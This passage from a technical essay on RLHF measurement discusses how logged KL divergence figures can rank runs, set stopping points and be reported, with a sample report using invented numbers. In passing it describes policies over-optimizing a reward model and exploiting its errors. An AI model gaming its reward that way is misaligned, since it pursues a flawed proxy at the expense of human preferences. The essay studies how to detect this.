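A KL figure can be useful during training even if it can't be used in a bound. Suppose several runs share the same reference, prompts, sampling settings and response lengths, and each run's logged figure is the true K divided by the same unknown constant. Ranking the runs by the logged figure then ranks them by K, and the ratio between two runs' bounds is also correct because the constant cancels.

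Part of the comparison in *Beyond Importance Sampling* therefore still holds. If PPO and the new method produce responses of equal length, the new method's bound is 8.5% lower whichever unit the paper used. But if the figures are per token and the new method's responses are 20% longer than PPO's, its bound per response would be higher.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as common practice to compare reinforcement learning algorithms at a fixed KL from the initial model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* supports this practice in one setup, where the gold reward depended only on the KL a policy reached.

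Developers can also use a consistent KL figure to decide when to stop training. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL coefficients and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. As KL rose, quality improved at first and then declined, until the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The plotted policies include one with a KL of 250. A developer with such a curve can stop later runs near the KL value where quality peaked, in whatever unit the log uses. This threshold comes from human judgments, so it doesn't depend on the σ√(2K) bound holding.

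In a similar check, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors. Reward was also roughly proportional to the square root of KL for much of training. This relationship would still hold if every KL value were wrong by the same factor, so a departure from it could serve as a warning even if the logged values were badly calibrated.

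The line alone doesn't show that most of training stays close to the initial policy, where small changes have predictable effects, though Bai and colleagues interpret it that way. In the first section's example with normally distributed rewards, the gain is σ√(2K) however far the policy has moved. Bai and colleagues also guess that the line might be an upper limit on reward for a given KL, and the σ√(2K) bound has the same shape.

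Instability can also be visible whatever unit the KL is reported in. *Beyond Importance Sampling* reports that KL kept rising in the GRPO run but leveled off in the other two, and interprets the rise as over-optimization of the reward.

These uses fail when the relationship between the figure and K changes. For example, if a developer chooses a stopping threshold with a fixed reference and then starts replacing that reference, training will stop too late. A threshold chosen for one method may also be wrong for another. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average reward were of similar quality, although the PPO policies had a higher KL.

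Monitoring KL on only one task can miss damage to another. At the first checkpoint for which Yuan reports KL, it was only 0.022 nats per token on extraction, but accuracy on sorting queries had already fallen by 12 points.

### The least a report has to publish

One measurement of the finished model is enough to establish K. With invented numbers, a developer could report it like this:

*We sampled one response to each of 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts, using the deployed model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The total log-ratio, computed with the sampler's own probabilities and measured from checkpoint A at a temperature of 1, averaged 24.6 nats per response, with a standard error of 0.5.*

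The statement gives the unit, the prompts, the sampling settings, the reference and the precision. It leaves out β, the form of the penalty and the schedule for replacing the reference because a direct measurement of the final divergence doesn't depend on them. Response length is also unnecessary if the figure is a total, but a pooled per-token average should be reported with the mean number of generated tokens.

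Unless the reward is bounded, the reader also needs σ for checkpoint A on the same prompts and evidence that the tails are light.

Some training systems already compute almost everything needed to measure a finished model's divergence from its reference model. Samuel and colleagues, for example, use exact next-token KLs on responses generated at most three updates earlier. A final pass with the finished weights, the deployed sampling settings and a fixed reference would complete the measurement.

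Developers can also publish the models so that readers can measure K. Yuan released the code, the test prompts and the trained adapters (small sets of added weights) for all 40 checkpoints. A reader could sample the trained model's own extraction answers to measure the KL that teacher forcing doesn't provide. If the true value is about 2.1 nats, ten answers to each of the 160 prompts would determine it to within roughly 5%. The list of released files doesn't mention the supervised adapter used as the reference, so a reader who couldn't find it in the repository would have to retrain it from the published data or measure KL from the public base model instead. If a model's weights are closed, only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can measure K.
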